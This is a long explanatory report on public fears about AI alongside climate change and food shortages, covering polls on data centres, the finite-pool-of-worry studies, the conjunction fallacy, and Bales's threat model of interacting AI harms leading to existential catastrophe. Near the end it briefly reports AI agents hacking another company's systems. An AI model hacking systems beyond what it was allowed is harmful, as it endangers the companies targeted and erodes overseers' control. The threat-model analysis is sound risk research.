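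This evidence counts against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. It is much less informative about the next five, ten or 20 years, which is what most of the fearful are worried about. The federal figures stop in May 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Even up-to-date figures would not settle the question, because a single year of data is consistent with both slow and rapid job losses. If exposed occupations kept falling one percentage point behind the rest each year, they would lose about a tenth of their jobs, relative to other work, in a decade. If the gap doubled every year, it would reach 16 points in the fifth year alone.

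Whether unrest followed would depend on more than the number of jobs lost. Some experts also include unemployment as a step in their threat models, but they have to explain why governments would fail to respond, and voters seem to want a response. In the King's College London study, 53 percent of the British public supported guaranteed retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the same share supported funding it with a tax on companies that replace workers. Mass unemployment might cause a lot of misery but very few riots if people received generous benefits and retraining, and could be much more dangerous if they didn't. Employment figures from 2026 can't show which outcome to expect.

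## Do people connect AI with climate damage and food shortages?

Most Americans are at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and strong concern grew quickly between 2025 and 2026. Much of the opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, is about water, electricity and quality of life nearby, and it is hard to tell how much is about the climate. There is much less evidence about food. No published poll appears to ask whether AI will cause food shortages or raise food prices, so people who fear both AI and hunger may not connect the two.

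### Concern about AI's environmental impact

In September 2025, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) and an energy institute at the University of Chicago surveyed 3,154 American adults. Forty-one percent were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, and 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned, according to AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025). Fewer were very or extremely concerned about cryptocurrency (29 percent), meat production (29 percent) or air travel (23 percent).

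A year later, 53 percent were very or extremely concerned about AI, an increase of 12 points, according to *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). The 2025 poll had a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

People were probably not ranking these industries by their effect on the climate, since livestock farming emits many times more greenhouse gas than data centres. AI may cause more concern because it is growing so fast, or because people find it easier to disapprove of a technology company than of the food they eat. "Environmental impact" can also include local problems, such as wells running dry or noise from cooling fans. Chapman University's 2026 item on AI harming the environment is just as broad.

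Still, people who worry about AI's environmental impact think that AI can make another problem worse, even if they don't expect a catastrophe.

In the 2025 survey, 91 percent of respondents said they had experienced extreme weather in the past year, and about nine in ten of those thought climate change had contributed, which comes to about 82 percent of all adults. If 72 percent were also at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, then more than half of Americans seem to hold both views, since the two groups must overlap by at least roughly 54 percent (72 + 82 − 100). That doesn't mean they blame AI for the weather they experienced, which would be hard to justify.

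### What people think data centres do

In a January survey, Pew Research Center (2026) described data centres as buildings full of computer equipment that powers streaming services, AI, online banking and other things. A quarter of adults had heard nothing at all about them. Pew asked the rest whether data centres are "mostly good or bad" for each of five things. The table combines the results for all adults with the party split from a second publication by Pew Research Center (2026).

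| Effect on | Mostly bad | Mostly good | Mostly bad (Democrats) | Mostly bad (Republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% | 50% | 31% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 44% | 33% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 37% | 24% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% | 15% | 10% |

The percentages include people who had never heard of data centres. Among those who had, about 52 percent thought data centres were bad for the environment, though more people saw a benefit than a harm for local jobs and tax revenue. Pew's description of data centres also mentioned streaming and banking, so some respondents may have been blaming those uses as well as AI.

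The parties differ more over the environment (19 points) than over energy bills (11 points). *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that opinion on both subjects had become more negative by September, though many people were still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them.

### The belief that AI will help

Some people expect AI to benefit the environment. In AP-NORC's 2025 survey, nearly twice as many Americans said AI will do more to hurt the environment as said it will do more to help. At most about 35 percent could have chosen "help", and the true share is probably well below that because some people presumably expected neither or weren't sure.

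Pew's figure of 4 percent is much lower, but Pew asked about data centres themselves, not what their computers are used for. A data centre might run on gas and make noise that keeps neighbours awake, while its software helps engineers add more wind power to the grid or helps a city prepare for floods. So the same person could tell Pew that data centres are bad for the environment and tell AP-NORC that AI will help it on balance.

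Neither result shows how many people expect AI to help with clean energy or adapting to a warmer climate, because the questions didn't mention those uses. In September 2026, CBS News found most Americans optimistic about AI's contribution to science, but that could mean new medicines as easily as better batteries or weather forecasts.

### Why people oppose data centres

Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent strongly oppose it (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

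 The 48 percent is a share of all adults, so more than two-thirds of the opponents feel strongly.

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, half of the opponents said data centres use too many resources. Eighteen percent mentioned water, 18 percent energy, and a further 16 percent pollution, including noise. About 22 percent raised quality-of-life concerns, such as traffic or land use, and roughly one in five had economic objections, such as higher utility bills and living costs, according to Techstrong.it's *Survey reveals emerging backlash against nearby data centers*.

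It is hard to tell from these categories how many people were thinking of the climate. An opponent who mentions energy could mean carbon emissions, higher bills or blackouts. Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old Republican in Virginia whom Ramakrishnan and Sanders interviewed, worries about how much electricity data centres use, but also thinks their computing power helps the United States compete with other countries. Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, objects that the decisions suit the company and not the community, which she could say even if the building ran entirely on solar power.

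E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a poll in which concerns about electricity prices and reliability outranked concerns about noise and environmental damage. But among people aged 18 to 24, more named job losses as a top concern (30 percent) than named electricity.

The evidence that data centres are raising power prices is mixed. E&E News cites federal data showing that prices rose 6.7 percent in one year, faster than inflation, but repairs to old infrastructure and extreme weather caused part of the increase. Some customers who blame AI for their bills may therefore be paying for storm damage. If climate change made those storms worse, these customers are blaming AI for a cost of climate change.

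### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to a Bloomberg report on the same page. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) set out to track measures including bans, limits on a centre's power use, zoning decisions and advisory questions, so some votes against the industry could block a project while others could only register disapproval.

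Ballots don't record voters' reasons, and journalists emphasised mostly local ones. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. People can have environmental objections, such as to exhaust from a generator near a school, without thinking about global temperatures.

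Local votes are also an odd way to act on a fear of climate change. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a company emits it, so moving a data centre to the next county helps the climate only if the new site has cleaner power. Moving it does spare residents the noise, the traffic and the demand on their water supply. Some voters may have hoped that enough local refusals would slow the whole industry, and their votes would make sense as climate policy.

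The near-uniform result also suggests that climate was not the main issue. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to see data centres as bad for the environment, so a vote mainly about the climate would probably have split more along party lines. Many of these places may lean Republican, because developers plan to build most new data centres in rural areas, though 87 percent of existing ones are in urban areas.

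The 41 places were not a random sample of America, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when a project is under discussion and somebody has organised against it. Gallup's national survey suggests that opposition is common elsewhere too, but people may oppose a nearby data centre while using AI every day. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centres also won congressional and governors' races. That is weaker evidence, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, so those candidates might have won anyway.

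### A missing question about food

No published poll or interview study appears to include a direct question about whether AI will affect the food supply, food prices, farmland or irrigation. The nearest evidence is people's objections to data centres. If 70 percent of American adults oppose a local data centre and 18 percent of those opponents mention water, about one adult in eight opposes a data centre and gives water as a reason. Some may be thinking of farmers' irrigation, others of their tap water or a river where they fish. Objections about land use could include the loss of farmland, and "living costs" could include groceries.

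The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 also doesn't show whether people connect AI with food shortages. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports public concern about data centres' effect on the water supply, electricity prices and power outages. All three matter to farms, food factories and supermarket freezers, but someone can worry about a power cut without thinking about its effect on food.

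People might also expect AI to cause hunger by leaving workers unemployed and unable to afford food. The British survey by King's College London asked about unemployment and civil unrest, but its published results don't cover hunger. A few commentators connect AI with hunger, and experts have described how AI could disrupt food supplies, but their views aren't evidence of what the public believes.

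Without a poll on whether people connect AI with food shortages, it is safest to treat these as separate fears when someone lists both, though some people may connect them. A pollster could learn more by asking people what might cause a food shortage in their country, without offering a list, and counting how many mention AI. Many would probably mention war or the weather, since both are causing hunger now.

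### The food situation in late 2026

The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, warned in November that the world could soon face its third global food crisis in six years, after those that followed Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026) reports that at least 266 million people face acute hunger, meaning they can't meet their daily food needs. WFP hopes to help 91 million people in 2027, about a third of them, at a cost of $12.1 billion.

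The figure of 266 million is for 2025, according to allAfrica's *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026), so it predates the war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. In March, WFP forecast that the war would push another 45 million people into acute hunger if oil stayed at around 100 dollars a barrel through June. By early June, a WFP director said the forecast was coming true, according to Space War's *Feared global hunger crisis 'coming to pass' as Mideast war lingers*.

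El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that disrupts rainfall across much of the world, could add at least 49 million more by the end of 2027, according to UN News (2026). The two forecasts can't simply be added together, because some people could be counted in both. They also have different starting points, nearly 320 million hungry people for the war forecast and 225 million for the El Niño forecast, presumably because they cover different countries.

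The war affects food partly through fertiliser. Before it began, about a third of the world's traded urea, the most widely used fertiliser, passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Shipments from the Gulf were still largely at a standstill more than six months later, according to *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026). The United Nations had drawn up a plan for safe passage, but in mid-October it was still waiting for the United States and Iran to agree. The official in charge warned that farmers would miss the planting season without a deal within weeks.

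Fertiliser shortages reduce the food supply only after a delay, because farmers who can't afford fertiliser still have last season's crop to sell. In June, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) said the greatest risk was "a fertilizer and production shock", not an immediate shortage. By December, high fertiliser and fuel costs were influencing farmers' plans for 2027. South Africa's maize planting could shrink by about 10 percent because of these costs and the risk of bad weather from El Niño, FAO reports. The war and El Niño have unrelated causes but are affecting some of the same farmers.

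FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots*, a joint release with WFP, lists 16 places where acute hunger is likely to worsen significantly by May 2027, up from 13 in June. El Niño is a major cause in three of the four new ones. In Central America's dry belt, the first growing season of 2026 was the driest in four decades, and many areas lost more than three-quarters of their crops. Conflict is among the main causes in 12 of the 16 hotspots, including Sudan and South Sudan, where there is a risk of famine. Food and nutrition aid to the five worst hotspots fell by 62 percent between 2022 and 2025. The two agencies don't list AI among the causes.

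The world as a whole is not running out of grain. FAO expects cereal production of 3 billion tonnes in 2026, only 1.7 percent less than the year before. That is about a kilogram per person per day, although much of it is used for animal feed and fuel. World food commodity prices fell 1.3 percent in November but were still 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier. American and British survey respondents are therefore more likely to have experienced this crisis through higher grocery bills or news reports than through empty shelves.

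### How many people fear a food shortage

Fear of food shortages is much harder to measure than food shortages are. Chapman's lists of fears for 2024 and 2025 include no item on food. Their item on drought is a poor substitute, since someone can fear drought for other reasons, such as wildfires or damage to their lawn.

The stockpiling of November 2026 is a more recent sign, but it doesn't show how many people were afraid. A few households buying large amounts could have caused much of the rise in canned food sales. Shoppers who had read about technical failures may have expected a week without card payments rather than a failed harvest. Some may have bought tins because they expected other people to do so, which is a sensible reason to stock up whether or not they had a view on AI, the climate or the Strait of Hormuz.

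There is also little sign that the countries most at risk of hunger are the most afraid of AI. In Public First's survey of 15 countries, Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, even though parts of Nigeria are among the five hunger hotspots that most concern FAO and WFP. This is only weak evidence that hunger by itself does not make people fear AI, because Nigeria is one country and the survey may well have missed people in camps and conflict zones.

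## Does fear of one crisis add to fear of another or displace it?

People who become afraid of one crisis might worry less about others, or they might worry more about those too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people paid less attention to climate change, but their worry about it stayed about the same and in some studies rose. In experiments on AI, headlines about human extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as job losses. No published study appears to have tested whether fear of AI changes fear of climate change or hunger.

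### What the two hypotheses predict

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that growing concern about one threat reduces concern about others. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1997 chapter by the psychologist Elke Weber, who wanted to explain why environmental concern rises and falls. If the hypothesis is right, someone who starts to worry about AI should worry less about the climate.

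Affect generalisation is the rival hypothesis that worry about one threat spreads to others, so someone worried about another crisis should also worry more about the climate. *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures* (Rinscheid and Koos, 2023) describes two ways this could happen. People may attribute their unease to the wrong threat, or one threat may remind them of another.

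Both hypotheses are about change within a person, so they are hard to test with a single survey. An anxious person may report high worry about everything without any one worry having caused the rest. Worry also differs between social groups. *Risk perception of climate change and global crises* (Paniello-Castillo, Döring and colleagues, 2025), a study of 12,476 people in Italy and Sweden, found that women, people on low incomes and people on the left saw higher risks from climate change, epidemics and economic crises alike. Billet and colleagues found that people who think the end of the world is near rate many kinds of risk as more severe, which could also reflect a general outlook.

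Displacement can happen without emotion. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a more deliberate version, in which people under acute pressure decide that a long-term hazard can wait. Someone who did this with climate change might still consider it just as dangerous as before.

### Climate concern during the pandemic

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019, before the pandemic, and surveyed the same people again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans are causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat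 to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose Covid-19.

Attention to climate change, however, fell on British Twitter, where the share of tweets containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020.

The survey had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic. Bushfires in Australia and climate protests at home also took place between the two rounds, and could have raised concern while Covid-19 lowered it. Studies of the 2008 recession did find that economic trouble displaced concern about the climate. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If worries become harder to displace as they become familiar, fear of AI, which is much newer, may be easier to displace.

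*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found a similar split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers, including Weber, who proposed the original hypothesis, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

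Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) presented an earlier version of the work in a poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, which drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. They report that when a person's worry about Covid-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. A naturally anxious temperament can't explain this, because it would have been there all along, but temporary stress, such as trouble at home, could.

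When Covid-19 got more attention in the tweets and articles, climate change and terrorism got less. The economy and unemployment got more, presumably because the pandemic was visibly putting people out of work. News about AI might similarly draw attention to unemployment and away from climate change, unless people also see a connection between AI and the climate.

Mc Call, Lopez Lumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, surveyed 1,049 people in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia in February 2021 and analysed the risk perceptions of 918 of them. People who felt more fearful and worried about the virus also felt more fearful and worried about climate change, thought it more likely to affect them, and expected worse consequences if it did. Each additional point of fear and worry about the virus, on a five-point scale, went with about a third of a point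 more fear and worry about climate change.

This fits affect generalisation, but it is weaker evidence than the British panel because Mc Call and colleagues questioned people only once and used nearly identical wording for both threats. People who tend to tick "very much" whatever the question would have produced the same pattern.

### War and concern about the climate

A war at home tests the finite pool of worry hypothesis more severely than a pandemic does. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed telephone interviews with a random sample of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from September and October 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale invasion. Respondents rated the war's impact on their lives from 0 to 10 and said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

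Just over half of respondents rated the war's impact at 10, meaning it had changed their lives completely. Among them, 56 percent were rather or very worried about the weather, compared with 44 percent of those who rated the impact at 5 or below. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe the first group as 2.35 times more likely to be highly concerned, after adjusting for age, sex and place of residence. That figure is an odds ratio, which divides the ratio of highly concerned to unconcerned people in one group by the same ratio in the other, so describing it as "times more likely" overstates the gap.

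Worry about the weather didn't rise steadily with the impact of the war. Among people who rated the war's impact from 6 to 9, only 40 percent were highly concerned. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only the most severe experiences make people more alert to other dangers. A simpler explanation is that some people favor the ends of scales, and would answer "10" and "very worried" to most questions. There are no prewar answers to check this against. Ukraine was also in a drought at the time, and some respondents may have been thinking of environmental damage from the war itself, such as the destruction of the Kakhovka dam.

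Błaszczyk and Dyczek go further and argue that Ukrainians see the war and climate change as parts of one cascading failure. Their results show that many of the same people fear both, but not that people see the two as connected, because neither question they analysed was about whether one crisis affects the other. By contrast, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, cites work that found less worry about climate change during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

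Rinscheid and Koos avoided the problem of temperament by running an experiment. In April 2022, they randomly assigned 5,438 German adults to imagine one of four versions of the coming autumn. In the first, the war in Ukraine had intensified, Russia had stopped delivering raw materials, and gas, electricity and food had become drastically more expensive. In the second, a new coronavirus variant had brought back restrictions on all areas of life. The third combined both crises, and in the fourth the war was over and the pandemic was mostly contained. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to pay more and to give up personal freedoms to limit climate change.

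The war scenario alone had no significant effect. The pandemic scenario raised willingness to pay by 0.13 points and willingness to give up freedoms by 0.15. Combining the two scenarios raised them by 0.13 and 0.22, so adding the war made no clear difference. The effect on willingness to give up freedoms was concentrated among people who already worried a lot about the climate or trusted the government.

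These effects are small, but they go against the finite-pool prediction. They are weaker evidence for affect generalisation, because Rinscheid and Koos measured willingness to make sacrifices, not worry. Some participants may have reasoned that if restrictions worked against a virus, they could also work against climate change.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite experiments by Genschel and colleagues that found the opposite, with mentions of Covid-19 or Russian aggression reducing Europeans' support for climate policy. Those experiments compared these messages with one about climate change alone, which may have raised support by itself. The German experiment used an autumn free of both crises as its comparison.

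These findings apply only partly to AI. The pandemic and the invasion came suddenly and affected people's daily lives, whereas most people know the worst dangers of AI from the news. In that respect AI resembles climate change. The studies are therefore a better guide to how a war or a food crisis would affect fear of AI than to how fear of AI would affect other fears. They give some reason to doubt Prideaux's claim that AI distracts people from the climate if the claim means that people worry less about it, but less reason if it means that they pay less attention to it.

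In Chapman University's 2026 survey, fear of a world war rose while most other leading fears fell. This is consistent with the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, but the survey didn't follow the same people from year to year, so it can't show whether individuals' fear of war displaced their other fears.

### Stress from four crises

Even if worries don't displace one another, having several may be bad for people. Kałwak, Weziak-Bialowolska and colleagues (2024), in *Young adults from disadvantaged groups experience more stress*, asked 403 Polish university students about the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, the cost of living and the ecological crisis. Forty-four percent found none of these very stressful, 31 percent found one very stressful and 25 percent found two or more. Only 2 percent, or about eight students, found all four very stressful. Including the milder answer "stressful"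 raises that share to 24 percent.

More students were stressed by all four crises than the roughly 16 percent expected if stress about each crisis were unrelated to stress about the others, so the stresses cluster. But severe stress more commonly came from a single crisis than from several, so Kałwak and colleagues go too far when they write that students who are stressed by one crisis are more commonly stressed by several.

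Students with more stress from the crises rated their physical and mental health lower and had more symptoms of depression. The correlations were modest, at −0.25 for health and 0.19 for depression. Women and students in financial difficulty reported more stress. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether the crises harmed students' health or whether students in poor health found everything more stressful. It also used a convenience sample, and 81 percent of the students were women.

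Kałwak and colleagues call the four crises a polycrisis, but they didn't ask students whether any of these crises made another worse. AI was not one of the four.

### Headlines about extinction

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from bias, misinformation and job losses, as critics often claim. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

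In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't make them think AI less capable of causing immediate harm. Their ratings of that risk were 0.18 points higher in the first experiment, which looks like affect generalisation, but the increase in the third was smaller and no longer significant after correction for the large number of tests.

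One result did hint at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. A calculation from the published figures shows that the third experiment is compatible with a drop of at most about 0.2 points, so any distraction from reading a few headlines is probably small.

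People in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because human extinction seems worse than any of the immediate harms. Perhaps people find it hard to rate how bad a disaster would be when they think it is very unlikely.

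The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study to support the claim in its title, but that claim is stronger than the results justify. If worries were complements, concern about immediate harms should have risen, but it mostly stayed the same.

The experiments also measured only what people thought soon after reading, and someone who reads such headlines every day for a year could react differently. Even if worry is unlimited, governments, newspapers and research funders have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms.

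The main limitation of Hoes and Gilardi's study as evidence on combined fear is that both kinds of threat came from AI. Their questionnaires covered the importance of other societal issues, but their article concentrates on AI. A headline about extinction probably wouldn't make readers stop worrying about their jobs, but it might change how much they worry about a drought.

### How likely are all the crises together?

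People often misjudge the chance that several things will all happen. In a classic example from their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

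In another of their examples, one group estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and a different group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 percent for any such flood and 3.1 percent for one caused by the earthquake, although the first category includes the second. Adding the earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes the story easier to believe but the event less likely. A story in which AI takes the jobs, the harvest fails and the shops run out of food could have the same effect.

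Suppose someone gives mass unemployment from AI a 30 percent chance by some date, a global food crisis 20 percent, and severe climate disruption 40 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

However vivid the story, the chance of all three crises happening can't exceed 20 percent, which is the chance of the food crisis. The chance of at least one happening is about 66 percent. On these numbers, a person could be right to feel that something terrible is probably coming and still be badly wrong to expect all three at once.

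But if one crisis helps to cause another, the joint chance is higher. The general rule is

P(all three) = P(unemployment) × P(climate disruption, given unemployment) × P(food crisis, given both).

The table applies this rule while keeping the three separate chances at 30, 20 and 40 percent.

| What the person believes | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| The crises have nothing to do with one another | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 2.4% |
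| Unemployment and climate disruption together raise the chance of a food crisis to 70% | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 8.4% |
| The same, and an AI boom big enough to cause mass unemployment also raises the chance of severe climate disruption to 60% | 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 12.6% |
| A food crisis happens only if both of the others do | 20% |

Someone who puts the chance at 12 percent may therefore just believe in stronger causal links than someone who says 2 percent, and is not necessarily committing a fallacy. Causal links could also bring the joint chance below 2.4 percent, for example if AI helped farmers grow more food in a hotter climate.

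A story about a causal link can also reasonably change the separate estimates. A person might put the chance of a food crisis at 20 percent while thinking only of droughts and wars, then hear that unemployed people may be unable to buy food. If this is convincing, the 20 percent was too low, and raising it also raises the highest possible estimate for the combination. The mistake is to put the combination above 20 percent while leaving the food crisis at 20.

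### Measuring beliefs about causal links

A high estimate could come from either a fallacy or a belief in causal links, so researchers need to know which links people believe in. Martin, Shier and colleagues (2026) show one way to find out in *Mental Models of Climate Policy Among the Public*, a working paper from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI). In October and November 2025, they asked 1,200 people in Ireland how climate change, climate policy, economic growth, and health and wellbeing affect one another.

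Four things make six pairs, and each pair can have an effect in either direction, so there were 12 possible effects. For each pair, respondents could answer that one thing increases or decreases the other, that neither affects the other, that there is some effect but they aren't sure what, or that they don't know. They practised first on the relationship between oversleeping and setting an alarm. At the end, they saw a diagram of their answers, which they could correct, and rated how well it matched their thinking. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7.

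Nearly all respondents (97 percent) reported at least one of the 12 effects, and they reported 4.9 on average. The most common beliefs were that growth improves wellbeing (55 percent) and that climate change worsens it (48 percent). For seven of the effects, the most common answer was "no effect".

People combined these beliefs in very different ways. Martin and colleagues looked for groups of respondents who shared a set of beliefs and found none. To check their method, they altered the data to contain two artificial groups, and found both using the same analysis. So pollsters shouldn't assume that people who fear AI, hunger and climate change all hold the same set of beliefs, or even one of a few sets.

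Asking people about a link may lead them to believe in it, as with other closed questions. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether people use these mental models when they judge a real policy.

The same design would work for AI, unemployment, climate disruption and food shortages, again with 12 possible effects. A respondent who answers that AI increases unemployment and that unemployment increases food shortages has described a causal chain, while one who worries about all four but answers "no effect" throughout has separate fears. The food question would need to distinguish between people being unable to afford food and shops having none. The survey would also need to ask when people expect each crisis.

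An experiment could come before the questions about links. Half the respondents would read a news report about AI and job losses, and the other half something neutral. Everyone would then rate their worry about the climate, food shortages and something plainly unrelated, such as an asteroid strike. If the report lowered the other worries, that would support the idea of a finite pool of worry. If it raised all of them, even worry about asteroids, the likely explanation would be affect generalisation. If it raised worry about food only among people who think unemployment leads to hunger, they would seem to be reasoning about causes. Reliably detecting an effect as small as those in the German experiment would take roughly 3,000 people in each group.

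## How do experts think AI could combine with other crises?

Experts who write about AI and combined crises mostly describe AI's own harms making one another worse. For example, job losses weaken governments, which then struggle to stop cyberattacks. These experts claim that one harm helps cause another, not just that the two happen at the same time, which goes further than most of the fears that pollsters measure. But experts have worked out the links between AI, jobs and politics in much more detail than any link between AI and climate change or hunger.

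### Seven harms from AI

Bales sets out the most orderly version of the argument, starting from three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many governments, companies and other human institutions continue to hold power, so nobody can safely defy the rest of the world.
- AI speeds up social change enough to cause harm, but people can still keep up, at least with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none has an unlimited appetite for resources, unlike the hypothetical "paperclip maximiser" that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

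Together, the assumptions rule out the familiar story in which a superintelligent system seizes control within days. Bales asks whether AI could still cause a catastrophe in a world that starts out much like ours. The paper doesn't defend the assumptions, so it is less useful to someone who expects AI to change everything in a few months.

According to the model, AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact in ways that make the total much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe.

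Bales discusses seven harms. Malicious people could use AI for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. AI systems that run hospitals or power grids could fail by accident. As many companies and governments adopt AI for their own reasons, wages could fall or unemployment could rise, and wealth and power could become more concentrated, even if nobody intends harm and no system malfunctions.

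Bales finished the paper in February 2025 and called the hacking abilities of language models "rudimentary". OpenAI's agents have since hacked into another company's systems, so this part of the argument is stronger now.

Bales writes that higher productivity and new tasks for people could make up for the work that AI takes over, as when computers created jobs in IT support. Unemployment could still rise for a time while workers learn new skills. The model therefore requires only a slump bad enough to damage other parts of society, not a permanent end to human work.

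The model covers mass unemployment, but the discussion leaves out food and the climate, the other two things people often fear alongside AI.

### How one harm could worsen another

Some of the interactions Bales describes involve just two harms. For example, hackers could steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon that AI helped design, or people left behind by rising inequality could become more receptive to disinformation. But the main argument is that several of the harms would reduce society's capacity to respond to problems, which would make all the others worse.

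This could happen in four ways. The first is that unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin, and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality rises, more people compete for a place in the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of people who have become poorer. The resulting instability weakens the state. About one in five people in Britain expect AI to cause unrest by eliminating jobs too quickly, and this theory describes one way that could happen.

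Responding to attacks and accidents uses up money, staff and attention. During Covid-19, British hospitals at times had little capacity left for anything else. A long series of disasters can also wear people down until they stop trying.

Rich people may not notice how bad things are, because they can pay for a private hospital when the public one shuts down and live in a gated community when there is violence elsewhere. Since they hold much of the power to act, society may act too late. This argument is weaker for harms that would also affect the rich, such as an engineered disease or a failure of the banking system.

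Disinformation and rapid change could make it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong, let alone what to do about it.

A simple calculation shows why interactions matter. Suppose that three harms each do 10 units of damage, and society can cope with 40. Added together they come to 30, which is manageable. If each of the three possible pairs does another 5 units of damage, the total is

3 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 45,

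which is more than society can cope with. Someone who studied the harms one at a time would have missed the danger. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of harms. Seven harms make 21 pairs, so at the same rates the interactions would do 105 units of damage and the harms themselves only 70.

A falling limit on the damage society can cope with better represents Bales's main argument. Suppose the three harms do no extra damage in pairs, but each lowers that limit by 4 units. The total damage is still 30, but it now exceeds the limit, which has fallen from 40 to 28.

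All these numbers are invented, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the interactions add to the damage or reduce it. If one of the three pairs reduced the damage by 5 units instead of adding 5, the total would be 35, and society would cope. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident could lead to strict regulation that prevents other harms, but concentrates on harmful interactions to examine how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for a threat model, but it means the paper can't show whether the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

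### From interacting harms to existential catastrophe

Bales sees three main ways in which the combined harms could permanently destroy humanity's potential.

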